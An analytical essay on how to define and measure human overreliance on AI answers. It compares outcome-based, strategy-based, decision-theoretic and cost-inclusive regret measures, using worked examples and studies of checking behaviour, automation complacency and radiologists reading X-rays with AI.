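A chatbot's tone doesn't affect how much work it takes to check an answer, so varying the tone is a useful test for bias. Yazan and colleagues wrote each of their chatbot's answers in two styles. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further, while the neutral version gave the same facts plainly. A browser extension recorded which other sites people opened.

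Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened other sites, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (log-odds 0.72, standard error 0.33). Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who found conflicting sources leaned towards the friendlier one without noticing. They emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance, so the warm tone may have made people more agreeable in general. The cost-benefit account could also still hold if warmth makes a chatbot seem more accurate, because people would then have been weighing costs based on a mistaken belief.

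Checking looks more like a habit than a decision made for each question. Of the 199 participants, 145 opened a non-AI site either on every question or on none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, but the question they were answering made almost no difference. People also did not check more often when the chatbot was wrong.

However, someone who weighed costs carefully might have behaved just as consistently. All six questions carried the same small reward, and the same button opened a web search for each. Someone who thought the search worthwhile for one question would probably have thought so for the next.

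People's accounts suggest more selective checking than the records do. Yazan and colleagues asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and classed 115 of the answers as describing checks made only under certain conditions. But the records show only 54 people opening a non-AI site for some questions and not others. Some of the rest may have checked selectively with another AI tool.

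Users make similar claims in interviews. A quarter of participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they decided whether to check by considering the consequences of an error. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular users said they assumed outputs were wrong until they had checked them, and had given up on AI for some tasks it could have done. The paper concludes that a language model saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing take less time than the old way of working. These people seem to weigh costs, at least when deciding which tasks to give a model, though people asked to explain their behaviour may make it sound more deliberate than it was.

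Records of real conversations show that users sometimes question a chatbot's answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations, perhaps because some users question answers more often or because some topics matter more. The true rate of checking may be higher, because the records don't include searches outside the chat. But the users may not be typical, because they all shared their conversations or agreed to have them collected.

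### Can a shortcut be a good use of attention?

A middle position, *resource rationality*, holds that mental shortcuts are often a sensible use of limited time and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues use the idea to explain why people fall back on a model's output when a task demands more thought than they can spare. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed it, judge a way of thinking by its results and by the effort it takes:

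Value of a strategy = expected benefit of the decisions it leads to − cost of the time and attention it uses

A person doesn't have to calculate this for every answer, because an automatic habit can pass this test if it works well on average. Anchoring can make sense for the same reason. Someone who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts it until more thought no longer seems worthwhile will usually stop too close to that answer, but will save effort. On this view, accepting an answer automatically isn't necessarily a mistake.

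The danger is that resource rationality can explain any behaviour after the fact. A defender can say that thinking took people a lot of effort if they skip an easy check, and that they enjoyed checking if they do it with nothing to gain, as in the mazes.

Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show how flexible such explanations are. In one experiment, the instructions explained the payments only once, at the start, and the payments made no significant difference to how often people with AI declined to answer (1% without payments, 2% with them). In two later experiments, a reminder accompanied every question, and the payments raised the figure from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7%. This suggests that people without the reminder were failing to think about the stakes, although the experiments also differed in other ways. But a defender of resource rationality can reply that remembering the payments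 takes attention too.

To make the theory testable, researchers would have to measure a person's costs and beliefs before predicting what the person will do. Suppose someone will pay up to 2 cents to avoid a one-minute check that reveals the right answer. They believe the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the check catches 90% of errors. They should start checking once a mistake costs them more than 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or about 22 cents. If they know a mistake costs $5 and still don't check, the theory's prediction is wrong.

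A defender might answer that the person's habit suits everyday life, where few wrong answers cost $5. The habit should then fade as the person gets used to the new stakes. If it persisted through hundreds of expensive mistakes, it would be hard to call it a good use of attention. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured the price people put on an easier check but didn't use it to predict whether those people would check. Without such predictions, the existing experiments show only that what people did is compatible with resource rationality.

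### Good reasoning from wrong beliefs

People can also weigh the costs correctly and still choose badly because they start from mistaken beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which reliance depends on how accurate people think the AI is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and what they think is at stake.

Suppose the treasurer can spend five minutes checking the newsletter total. By the earlier formula, the check is worth 12.15 minutes, so the treasurer should do it. Any one of three mistaken beliefs would change that decision:

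| What the treasurer believes | The truth | What the check seems to be worth | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right 99% of the time | 95% | 2.43 minutes | 12.15 minutes |
| A quick glance reveals 80% of errors | 20% | 2.43 minutes | 9.72 minutes |
| A mistake costs 100 minutes | 300 minutes | 3.15 minutes | 12.15 minutes |

In the first row, the treasurer accepts the total and has a regret of about 7 minutes, even though the reasoning was sound. Overrating a *careful* check has the opposite effect on the decision, because it makes checking look more worthwhile than it is. That treasurer does the check but then trusts the result too much.

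In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' paid experiments, people could win or lose 10 cents on each answer or decline for free. Those with access to AI reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If we treat that figure as a probability, they could expect to gain about 4.7 cents per question by answering. They answered 98% of the questions and got only 17% right, so they lost about 6.4 cents per question. Answering made sense given what they believed, but they would have done better to decline every question.

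Wrong beliefs don't explain every bad choice. In the same experiment, people without AI had an average confidence of only 37.7 but declined just 21% of the questions, so they probably answered many that, by their own estimate, they should have declined.

People with AI had some reason to be confident. The model in the experiment was almost always wrong, but several leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to better answers could reasonably have expected good ones from this model.

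### Why don't people learn from their mistakes?

An unchecked error often goes unnoticed, so the user learns nothing from it. Suppose the treasurer accepts 100 totals without checking, and five of them are wrong. A club member spots one error, and nobody notices the other four. The treasurer knows of one mistake in 100 and concludes that the model is right 99% of the time, which is the first mistaken belief in the table. After 1,000 totals, the treasurer will know of about 10 mistakes and be even more confident in the same wrong figure.

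A careful treasurer would allow for unnoticed errors, but can't know how many there are without checking some totals. Someone who is too pessimistic about the model checks often, finds few errors, and learns that they can check less, while someone who is too optimistic doesn't make the checks that would reveal their mistake. People who avoid AI entirely can also stay wrong, since they never see how well it would have done.

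In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where people got no feedback, each additional wrong chatbot answer lowered overall confidence by an estimated 1.1 points out of 100, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each answer, before learning whether it was right. They were about equally confident when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. Still, a 10-point increase in confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

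Most of the overconfidence in that first experiment was present even without the chatbot. People working alone reported 65% confidence and got 46% of the problems right, a gap of about 20 points. With the chatbot, they reported 77% confidence and got about 51% right, a gap of about 26 points. People were rating their own final answers, so these ratings are only indirect evidence of how accurate they thought the chatbot was.

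Yazan and colleagues asked more directly about the chatbot. People who thought a question was hard for it were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but also its correct ones. When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to find the right answer, which suggests that they overrated their ability to recognise an error. But people rated both difficulty and familiarity after answering, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had found.

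Information about specific answers may help people decide which ones to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people whose language model indicated its uncertainty about each answer searched the internet themselves for 38.4% of the questions it answered correctly and 53.1% of those it answered incorrectly. Without this cue, the figures were 48.3% and 57.0%. People with the cue searched significantly less when the model was right than when it was wrong. But they didn't search significantly less than people without it, so this is only weak evidence that the cue changed their behaviour.

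Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI errors had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where an AI tended to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Most users already know that a chatbot can be wrong, so a general warning gives them little reason to check one answer rather than another.

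## Should overreliance be defined by the effort checking takes?

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have judged well whether checking was worth the effort, judged it from mistaken beliefs, or never thought about it. The standard definition counts all three cases as overreliance because it depends only on whether the accepted answer was wrong. Other definitions also depend on how likely the answer was to be wrong given what could be known beforehand, how serious an error would be, or how much effort checking would take.

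### Judging by the outcome

Fok and Weld call the standard approach *outcome-graded reliance*, because it classifies a user's reliance by whether the output turned out to be correct. They object that nobody can apply this definition until the result is known, and they ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then has an unlucky outcome. They also object that it classifies identical cases differently. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information, and an AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although the officer could not have told the two borrowers apart from their applications.

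The loan example only partly applies to language models. Nobody can know today whether a borrower will default next year, but a lease summary is already right or wrong when the café owner reads it. If two summaries look equally reliable, someone can still tell them apart by checking. Whether the owner should have done so depends on how much work it would have taken, which a score based on outcomes doesn't measure.

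Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, they should obviously accept the AI's. Yet in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, accepting its answer counts as overreliance. The effort of checking further strengthens the case for accepting the answer. Suppose the task takes half an hour and a five-minute check catches 90% of errors. By the earlier formula, the check is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the person more than about 15,400 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

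Outcome-graded reliance can also look excellent while the results are poor. Fok and Weld describe Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both of them see immediately whether it is right, so they accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves:

- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% correct
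- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% correct

Both have essentially perfect outcome-graded reliance, because they accept the AI's answer exactly when it is correct. In 1,000 images, Blake replaces a wrong AI answer with another wrong answer about 450 times, and each of these rejections counts as appropriate. This example is less damaging than the others, since a measure of reliance needn't also measure how good people are at the task. But a good reliance score doesn't show that someone makes good decisions.

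The standard measure has a reasonable defence. Experimenters know the right answers in advance, so they don't have to wait for an outcome, and luck largely averages out over many decisions. The overreliance rate then measures how often users accepted the AI's errors, which is useful for a hospital or a court to know. The measure becomes a problem when researchers also use it to judge whether those users behaved badly.

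For open-ended uses with no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest going further and judging reliance by its results in the user's life. Overreliance would mean relying on a language model and not achieving the desired outcome. Luck would then matter even more, because a person who follows sound interview advice from a chatbot but loses the job to a better candidate would have overrelied.

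### Judging by the odds

Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which a user should accept the AI's recommendation when the AI can be expected to outperform the user, and reject it otherwise. By this standard, the patient who chose the best doctor acted appropriately whatever happened next, and the loan officer's reliance is judged the same way on both applications.

It is hard to decide what information the expectation should use, and Fok and Weld list several possibilities. A person might know only that the AI has usually done better in the past, and so defer to it every time. A photographer might know that a camera's automatic exposure works well except in snow, and override it there. Someone else might know that an AI rarely gives a false positive, and so accept its positive answers and scrutinise only the negative ones. Each extra piece of information changes which acceptances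 count as appropriate.

Taken far enough, this turns strategy-graded reliance back into outcome-graded reliance. If the expectation used everything a full check would reveal, the chance that a particular lease summary is right would be either 0 or 1, and accepting a wrong one would always be a mistake. So the definition needs to limit what the user should have found out before deciding, and the obvious limit is the point where finding out more stops being worth the effort.

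Fok and Weld's rule is to rely on whichever party is most likely to be correct, which leaves out both the effort of checking and how long the user's own work would take. This is surprising, because the rest of their paper argues that explanations help by making answers easier to verify. They also mention reaching decisions with fewer resources as one way in which people and AI could do better together than apart. Their rule offers a choice only between the AI's answer and the user's own, with no option to check the AI's answer before falling back on the user's.

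### What would a perfect reasoner do?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea of judging by the odds into something experimenters can calculate. They begin with a contradiction in the standard approach. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a user accepts 8 of its 10 wrong answers and rejects 5 of its 90 right ones. The user makes 13 mistakes but would have made only 10 by accepting every answer. The standard approach would still suggest overreliance, because the overreliance rate is 80% and the underreliance rate is below 6%.

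Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's *reliance level* as how often they side with the AI when the two disagree:

Reliance level = Pr(final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They compare this with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would side with the AI. This decision-maker sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. People overrely on the AI if they side with it more often than this decision-maker would, and underrely if they side with it less often.

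An invented example shows how the calculation works. The club treasurer and a language model have each sorted the year's receipts into equipment and running costs, and they disagree about 100 of them. Since there are only two categories, either the treasurer or the model is right about each of these receipts. Sixty are from large shops, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 40 are from small suppliers, where it is right only 30% of the time.

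| How the treasurer settles the disagreements | Sides with the model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0% | 34 |
| Always takes the model's answer | 100% | 66 |
| Takes the model's for shops, keeps own for suppliers | 60% | 82 |
| Takes the model's for all shops and 10 suppliers | 70% | 78 |
| Takes the model's for 50 shops and 20 suppliers | 70% | 66 |

The *rational baseline* is the number of correct answers from the better of the two blanket policies, 66. The *rational benchmark* is the highest number possible with all the information, 82. The treasurer could therefore gain at most 16 correct answers by choosing case by case.

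Suppose the treasurer does what the last row describes. The treasurer then gets 16 fewer correct answers than the benchmark, a loss that Guo and colleagues would split in two. An ideal person who had to side with the model 70 times would get 78 right, 4 fewer than the benchmark, so 4 of the 16 come from relying on the model too often. They call this *reliance loss*. The other 12 come from siding with the model on the wrong receipts, which is *discrimination loss*. Reliance loss is 25% of the possible gain, and discrimination loss is 75%.

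The split can change what a researcher should recommend. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, whose co-authors included Fok and Weld. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to help because the explanations made people overrely on the AI. People did side with the AI more often than the ideal person would have, but nearly all the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would have done little good, but helping them recognise the questions it was bad at might have helped a lot.

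Hindsight is hard to keep out of the calculation, though. Every admission question is different, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on a particular one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded results as the true chances, so the ideal person in effect knows the answers in advance. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore come from questions that nobody could have told apart beforehand. Guo and colleagues also ran a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and report that it supports their conclusions.

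A bigger problem with using the benchmark as a standard for everyday users is that it assumes examining information takes no effort. The ideal person "perfectly perceives" everything provided, however long it would take a real person to read. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation can't improve this ideal person's choices, because it adds no information beyond the case and the AI's answer. Real participants gave up part of their pay for a highlighted route through a maze, but by this reasoning the route is worthless, since anyone with unlimited attention could find it from the maze itself.

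Suppose the treasurer's list of receipts doesn't show where they came from, so finding out takes a minute each, and a receipt in the wrong category takes five minutes to fix later. Looking up all 100 takes 100 minutes and leaves 18 mistakes, which take another 90 minutes to fix, for a total of 190. Taking the model's answer every time leaves 34 mistakes, which take 170 minutes to fix. The treasurer should therefore accept all the model's answers. Yet under Guo and colleagues' framework, doing so is overreliance with a reliance loss of 100%, because the treasurer gains none of the 16 extra correct answers possible under the benchmark.

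This criticism of the framework matters little for laboratory studies, where the case is short and already on the participant's screen. The framework also assumes that people have reached their own answer before they consider the AI's, so they have already put in the effort of doing the task. But people often ask a language model for an answer to avoid that effort. Someone could adapt the framework to these people by subtracting effort from the payoff and letting the ideal person decide how much to look at.

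### Counting the effort

The cost-inclusive definition does this. It counts acceptance as excessive only if checking, or doing the task oneself, was worth its cost beforehand. In the earlier notation, accepting an output is overreliance only if

(1 − p)L > the smaller of the cost of checking and the cost of doing it alone

The difference between the two sides is the user's regret, so the definition also measures the degree of overreliance. Accepting an answer unchecked when a check would have saved half a minute on average is technically overreliance, but hardly worth worrying about.

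Biswas uses regret in this sense as the main measure of how well simulated users choose. It compares them with an "oracle" that has the true probability of each result but no information about which answers will be wrong. The oracle chooses whichever option is best after subtracting effort: solving alone, accepting or verifying. The user in the earlier example who scored 0.15 for overreliance had no regret because the oracle would also have accepted every answer.

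Biswas also shows that any overreliance score splits into a part that would remain if everyone made the best choice and a part due to departures from that choice. The second part can be negative. For example, a treasurer who spends 25 minutes checking every newsletter total will accept only 10% of the wrong ones, while someone making the best choice would accept all of them. The treasurer has an excellent overreliance rate but wastes nearly 13 minutes each time.

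The simulations are less convincing than the algebra. On hard tasks, users with a good AI had a regret of 0.441 and an overreliance score of 0.119, while those with a poor AI had a lower regret of 0.167 and a higher overreliance score of 0.280. Biswas explains the lower regret by saying that users with the poor AI would also have done badly alone, but in the model, users do equally badly alone on hard tasks whichever AI they have. The users with the good AI were right about 84% of the time, so wrong answers could account for at most about 0.16 of their regret. The rest of the 0.441 would have to be wasted effort, which seems like a lot. The result that someone can have zero regret and still accept wrong answers doesn't depend on these figures.

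The treasurer's accounts show where the definitions disagree. For the newsletter, the treasurer's own sums are always right, a check takes 25 minutes, and a mistake costs 300. For the grant claim, suppose that the treasurer is right only 90% of the time, a check takes five minutes, and a mistake costs 3,000. The model is right 95% of the time in both cases, and the treasurer accepts its total without checking:

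| Use of the total | Result | Outcome-graded | Strategy-graded | Cost-inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Right | Appropriate | Overreliance | Reasonable |
| Newsletter | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance | Reasonable |
| Grant claim | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate | Overreliance |
| Grant claim | Wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate | Overreliance |

The strategy-graded and cost-inclusive verdicts don't depend on luck, but they are opposites. Under the strategy-graded definition, the treasurer is wrong to rely on the model for the newsletter because the treasurer is more accurate, even though using that accuracy would take 30 minutes and save an expected 15. Accepting the grant total is right under this definition because the model is more accurate than the treasurer, even though a five-minute check would cut the expected time lost from 150 minutes to about 35.

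Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people verify. This would also catch the treasurer who got lucky with the grant claim, since heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures show no problem. But it would flag the newsletter too, where no check was worth making. When Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 1,339 reported AI incidents, they similarly counted cases in which people relied on a system without "adequate" verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The cost-inclusive definition can be read as an attempt to specify what "adequate" means.

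It also changes how we should judge the two café owners. One signed a lease after reading a summary that misstated the notice period but cited the clause, and the other signed after reading a summary that left out a personal liability clause. Calling the first owner careless and the second unlucky seems natural, but it depends on knowing which error each summary contained, which neither owner knew when signing.

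Suppose both summaries cited clauses for everything they mentioned, and each owner could have looked these up in ten minutes. Suppose also that 5% of such summaries are faulty and that this check would expose 45% of the faults, mainly the misstatements. Checking is then better than signing straight away if a faulty summary loses its owner more than about 7.4 hours on average. In that case both owners overrelied to the same degree, even though the check would have saved only one of them. The cost-inclusive definition separates them only if something visible beforehand made one summary easier to check, such as citations in one and none in the other.

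### The same argument about watching machines

Researchers who study how people supervise automated machinery had a similar dispute about *complacency*, which investigators often blame in accident reports when an operator fails to notice a fault. In 2000 the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. To show complacency, an investigator has to establish how often the operator should have looked, then show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also warned that apparently complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

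A simple example shows what an optimal rate of looking means. Suppose a machine fails about once every 100 hours, each look at it takes a minute, and every hour that a failure goes unnoticed creates 200 minutes of extra work. If the operator looks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the expected cost in each hour of operation is:

1/T + (1/100) × (T/2) × 200 = 1/T + T minutes

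This is lowest, at two minutes per hour, when T is 1, so the operator should look once an hour. Looking every three hours is complacent and raises it to 3.3 minutes per hour, but looking every ten minutes raises it further, to 6.2. An operator who looks once an hour still takes half an hour on average to notice a failure, and an investigator who sees only that delay might well call it complacency.

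*Outcome-graded* judgements have misled people in practice too. Aerossurance describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015. Track workers had walked back from a site in the morning without arranging for trains to be stopped, and nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. The team later agreed complacency was a factor. They presumably ran much the same risk on both walks, but the first looked like good judgement because no train came.

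*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the optimal-rate idea to data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It measures how far people's division of attention falls short of the best possible one. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The optimum in that simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the example of the machine, an operator should look about a third as often if failures become ten times rarer. So the optimum has to be calculated for each task, and intuition may be a poor guide to it.

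The same Aerossurance article reports a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist, to replace "complacency" with two ideas. An operator may not perceive a risk, or may perceive it and decide it is acceptable. The same distinction applies to the use of language models. A treasurer who thinks the model is right 99% of the time has misjudged the risk, while one who knows about the 5% error rate and still accepts the newsletter total is tolerating the risk, which is sensible in that case.

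### Does the definition make the problem disappear?

Critics could reasonably object that defining overreliance by the effort checking takes only relabels the problem. If most checks take too long to be worthwhile, accepting a wrong answer usually no longer counts as overreliance, but just as many people act on wrong answers.

A more troubling version of this objection is that a company could reduce its users' overreliance, by this definition, just by removing the links to its sources. Suppose the treasurer always accepts the newsletter total. This has a regret of about 7 minutes when a check takes 5 minutes, but the regret falls to zero if the software changes so that a check takes 25. Something similar may happen without bad intent, because Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as AI improves and its outputs become more convincing.

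The objection is right that regret is an inadequate measure of software, because regret compares a choice with the other available options and can't show that the options themselves have become worse. The expected loss from the best option does show this. When the check takes 25 minutes instead of 5, the lowest expected loss in getting the newsletter total rises from 7.85 minutes to 15, even for a treasurer who chooses perfectly. The designer is responsible for that rise, not the user. Moray and Inagaki made much the same point about blaming operators for poor systems.

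However, defending a product by saying its users have no regrets would be circular, because a vendor could easily pass that test by making checking nearly impossible.

### Does it excuse laziness?

Checking costs more for someone who hates doing it. If the definition counts that dislike, a sufficiently lazy person never overrelies on anything.

This excuse is weaker when a check saves more time. For a treasurer whose own sums are reliable, a five-minute check of the grant total saves about 134 minutes on average. To justify skipping it, the treasurer would have to find five minutes of checking as unpleasant as more than two hours of other work. The same check saves only about 12 minutes for the newsletter, so a treasurer who finds checking two and a half times as unpleasant as other work could reasonably skip it. That much dislike doesn't seem outrageous when the worst result is having to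 apologize to the members.

An employer might still object to counting a worker's distaste for checking as part of the effort. The definition works equally well with a standard measure of effort, such as the time a typical competent person would need. A standard measure makes more sense for judging whether someone did their job properly, and a personal one makes more sense for predicting what they will do. Results based on different measures can't be compared, so researchers would have to state which they used.

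Convenient beliefs are a more serious loophole. A definition based on the user's own beliefs would excuse a treasurer who doesn't feel like checking and so decides that the model is nearly always right. Biswas's oracle closes this loophole by using the true chances, so a treasurer who wrongly assumes 99% accuracy still has regret. But so does someone who was misled by a false advertisement and had no way of knowing better. This is tolerable as long as regret measures only how far a choice fell short, not whether the person deserves blame for it.

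### Whose costs count?

So far the treasurer has borne the whole loss. Suppose instead that a mistake takes up 300 minutes of the treasurer's time and 2,700 minutes of other people's, and that a check takes 25 minutes. If only the treasurer's time counts, accepting the total has no regret. If everyone's time counts equally, accepting uses up 150 minutes on average and adding up the receipts uses up 30, so accepting has a regret of 120 minutes.

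The cost-inclusive definition doesn't determine which of these figures to use, and presenting the first as the second would be misleading, because "reasonable for the treasurer" is a different claim from "reasonable". Outcome-graded reliance avoids the problem only by leaving out the size of the loss, so an error that wastes 2,700 minutes of other people's time counts the same as a harmless one. Any figure for regret therefore needs a statement of whose losses it includes.

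### Harm that no one should have prevented

Relying on a model can cause harm even when every choice to do so was a good one. A patient who receives the wrong drug because of an unchecked error is harmed just as much if checking would have been a poor use of the doctor's time. Ibrahim and colleagues also list slower harms. People who stop doing a task may lose the skill for it, and writing may become more uniform as more people use the same models.

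Loss of skill is a particular problem for the cost-inclusive definition, because a series of choices with no regret can leave someone worse off. Suppose the treasurer accepts every newsletter total for two years, which is the best choice each time, but the lack of practice lowers the treasurer's own accuracy from 100% to 90%. Then the treasurer has to prepare a grant claim, and checking the model's total takes 25 minutes. A treasurer in practice would add up the receipts by hand in 30 minutes. The out-of-practice treasurer's best option is to check the model's total, at an expected cost of about 55 minutes. Regret is zero throughout, because it is measured only against the options the treasurer still has.

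In principle, the calculation can count lost practice against accepting. For the newsletter, accepting saves the treasurer 15 minutes compared with doing the sums, so the treasurer should go back to doing them by hand if each missed session adds more than 15 minutes of future work. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that figure for most skills. It may be better to treat lost practice as a separate problem. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from *overdependence*, a long-run pattern of replacing one's own judgement and learning, and add that either can occur without the other. A definition of overreliance doesn't have to cover overdependence, but someone who measures only regret will miss it.

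### Two numbers instead of one

Most of these objections are to using regret alone. Researchers can report both how often users act on wrong outputs and, separately, how much users lose by not making the best choice.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, similarly argue for separating how people use an AI from how good the results are. In one example, an AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven of the ten. The person gets all ten decisions right by following the seven right recommendations and overriding the rest, but only four by following all three wrong ones and overriding three right ones. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% with the same amount of reliance. Conversely, two interface changes can raise accuracy equally even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other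 less often.

Schoeffer and colleagues define decision quality in terms of correct and wrong decisions, and they expressly exclude efficiency. Their approach therefore wouldn't show whether the improvement was worth the time people spent on it. Regret supplies that part. For a treasurer whose own sums are always right, the two numbers look like this:

| Treasurer's choice | Wrong totals used | Regret |
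|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, 25-minute check, accepts | 5% | 0 minutes |
| Newsletter, 5-minute check, accepts | 5% | 7 minutes |
| Grant claim, 5-minute check, accepts | 5% | 129 minutes |
| Newsletter, 25-minute check, does the check | 0.5% | 13 minutes |

The first three rows have the same error rate but call for different responses. In the first, lecturing the treasurer would be pointless, and only a more accurate model or an easier check would help. In the third, the treasurer already has a good check and should use it. The last row has by far the lowest error rate, but the treasurer would be better off checking less. Reporting only one of the two numbers would hide each of these differences.

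Regret is harder to calculate than an overreliance rate because it requires estimates of the loss, the time needed to check, and how many errors a check would catch. People can dispute all of these estimates, unlike a count of the wrong answers participants accepted. That is a good reason to keep publishing the overreliance rate, but not to treat it as a measure of bad judgement. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers who don't adopt the strategy-graded definition should stop using the term "appropriate reliance". A smaller change would be enough. Researchers could call the existing figure the share of wrong outputs accepted, which is what it measures, and say that people relied *too much* only when a better option was worth the effort.

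## How can one measure whether a user checked too little?

To show that a better option was worth the effort, a researcher needs the same six numbers as the treasurer. Researchers can estimate all six, but experiments on overreliance usually record little more than whether people accepted the answers.

| What to estimate | How to estimate it | What researchers often have instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (p) | Mark a sample of the AI's answers to the same kind of question | An average over many kinds of question |
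| Own accuracy (q) | Have similar people do the task without AI | No group that works alone |
| Cost of doing the task (c_w) | Time the people who work alone | No group that works alone |
| Verification cost (c_v) | Require some users to check, and time them | Total time with AI |
| Detection rate (e) | Plant errors, require a check, and count how many errors people find | Final answers from a mix of people who checked and people who didn't |
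| Loss from error (L) | Set it with payments in a laboratory, or work out who loses what in practice | No estimate |

Total time on a task is a poor measure of the time spent checking. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* reports that radiologists took 159.8 seconds per case with AI-drafted reports and 189.2 seconds without, and that reviewers found no difference in quality. But the 159.8 seconds include reading the image and correcting the draft as well as checking it. Timing only the people who choose to check doesn't solve the problem, because they may be the ones who find checking easy, and their times would then underestimate how long it takes everyone else.

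Measuring the detection rate also requires people who had to check the answers. Irons and colleagues came close, because nearly everyone in their experiment opened the material. People with the full article accepted about 26% of the wrong answers, so they caught about 74%.

The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a researcher may not need an exact figure. Rearranging the earlier formulas gives the loss at which accepting stops being the best choice:

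Checking beats accepting when L > (c_v / ((1 − p)e) + c_w) / q

Doing it alone beats accepting when L > c_w / (q − p), provided q is greater than p

A user who accepts an answer without checking has relied too much if the loss is above the lower of these two thresholds. It is much easier to judge whether a mistake would take more than an hour of someone's time than to estimate the exact loss.

### One radiologist and 38 X-rays

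Huang and colleagues show how to get some of these numbers from real data. They use an experiment from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and gave a probability for each of several conditions. In the part that Huang and colleagues use, each radiologist read the same 60 cases both ways, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the first.

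Huang and colleagues work through the figures for one radiologist and 38 cases. They count a case as correct only if the diagnosis matches the experts' on all 14 conditions, which is a demanding standard:

| Who read the X-ray | Share correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.447 | 17 |
| AI alone | 0.368 | 14 |
| Radiologist with AI | 0.395 | 15 |

The AI was wrong on 24 cases, and the radiologist with AI got one more case right than the AI did. In the model, a radiologist who catches an error redoes the case and is then right only 44.7% of the time. One corrected case therefore implies about 2.2 caught errors:

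e = (1/38) / (24/38 × 17/38) = 0.093

The radiologist caught about 9.3% of the AI's errors. Each case took 172.5 seconds without AI and, according to Huang and colleagues, 116.8 seconds with it. Redoing the cases with caught errors accounts for about 10.1 of those 116.8 seconds, which leaves 106.7 seconds for checking, or 62% of the time needed to do the work alone.

The 116.8 seconds is an adjusted figure, however. The recorded time with AI was longer than the 172.5 seconds a diagnosis took without it. Huang and colleagues argue that some of the recorded time was spent entering findings into the software, and they subtract an estimate of this. For every case where the radiologist agreed with the AI, they subtract the full 172.5 seconds. This seems far too much, since it leaves no time for diagnosis in the cases the radiologist read alone. Without the subtraction, checking took at least 162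 seconds, or 94% of the time needed to do the work alone. In the full experiment, with 227 radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI slowed people down by about 4%.

The detection rate is even less reliable, because a single case can change it substantially. If the radiologist had got 14 cases right with AI instead of 15, the rate would have been zero, and with 16 it would have been 18.6%. Huang and colleagues also excluded cases in which a clinician overrode a correct AI diagnosis (4.9% of all cases), because their model does not account for them. Restoring one such case for this radiologist would also reduce the estimated detection rate to zero.

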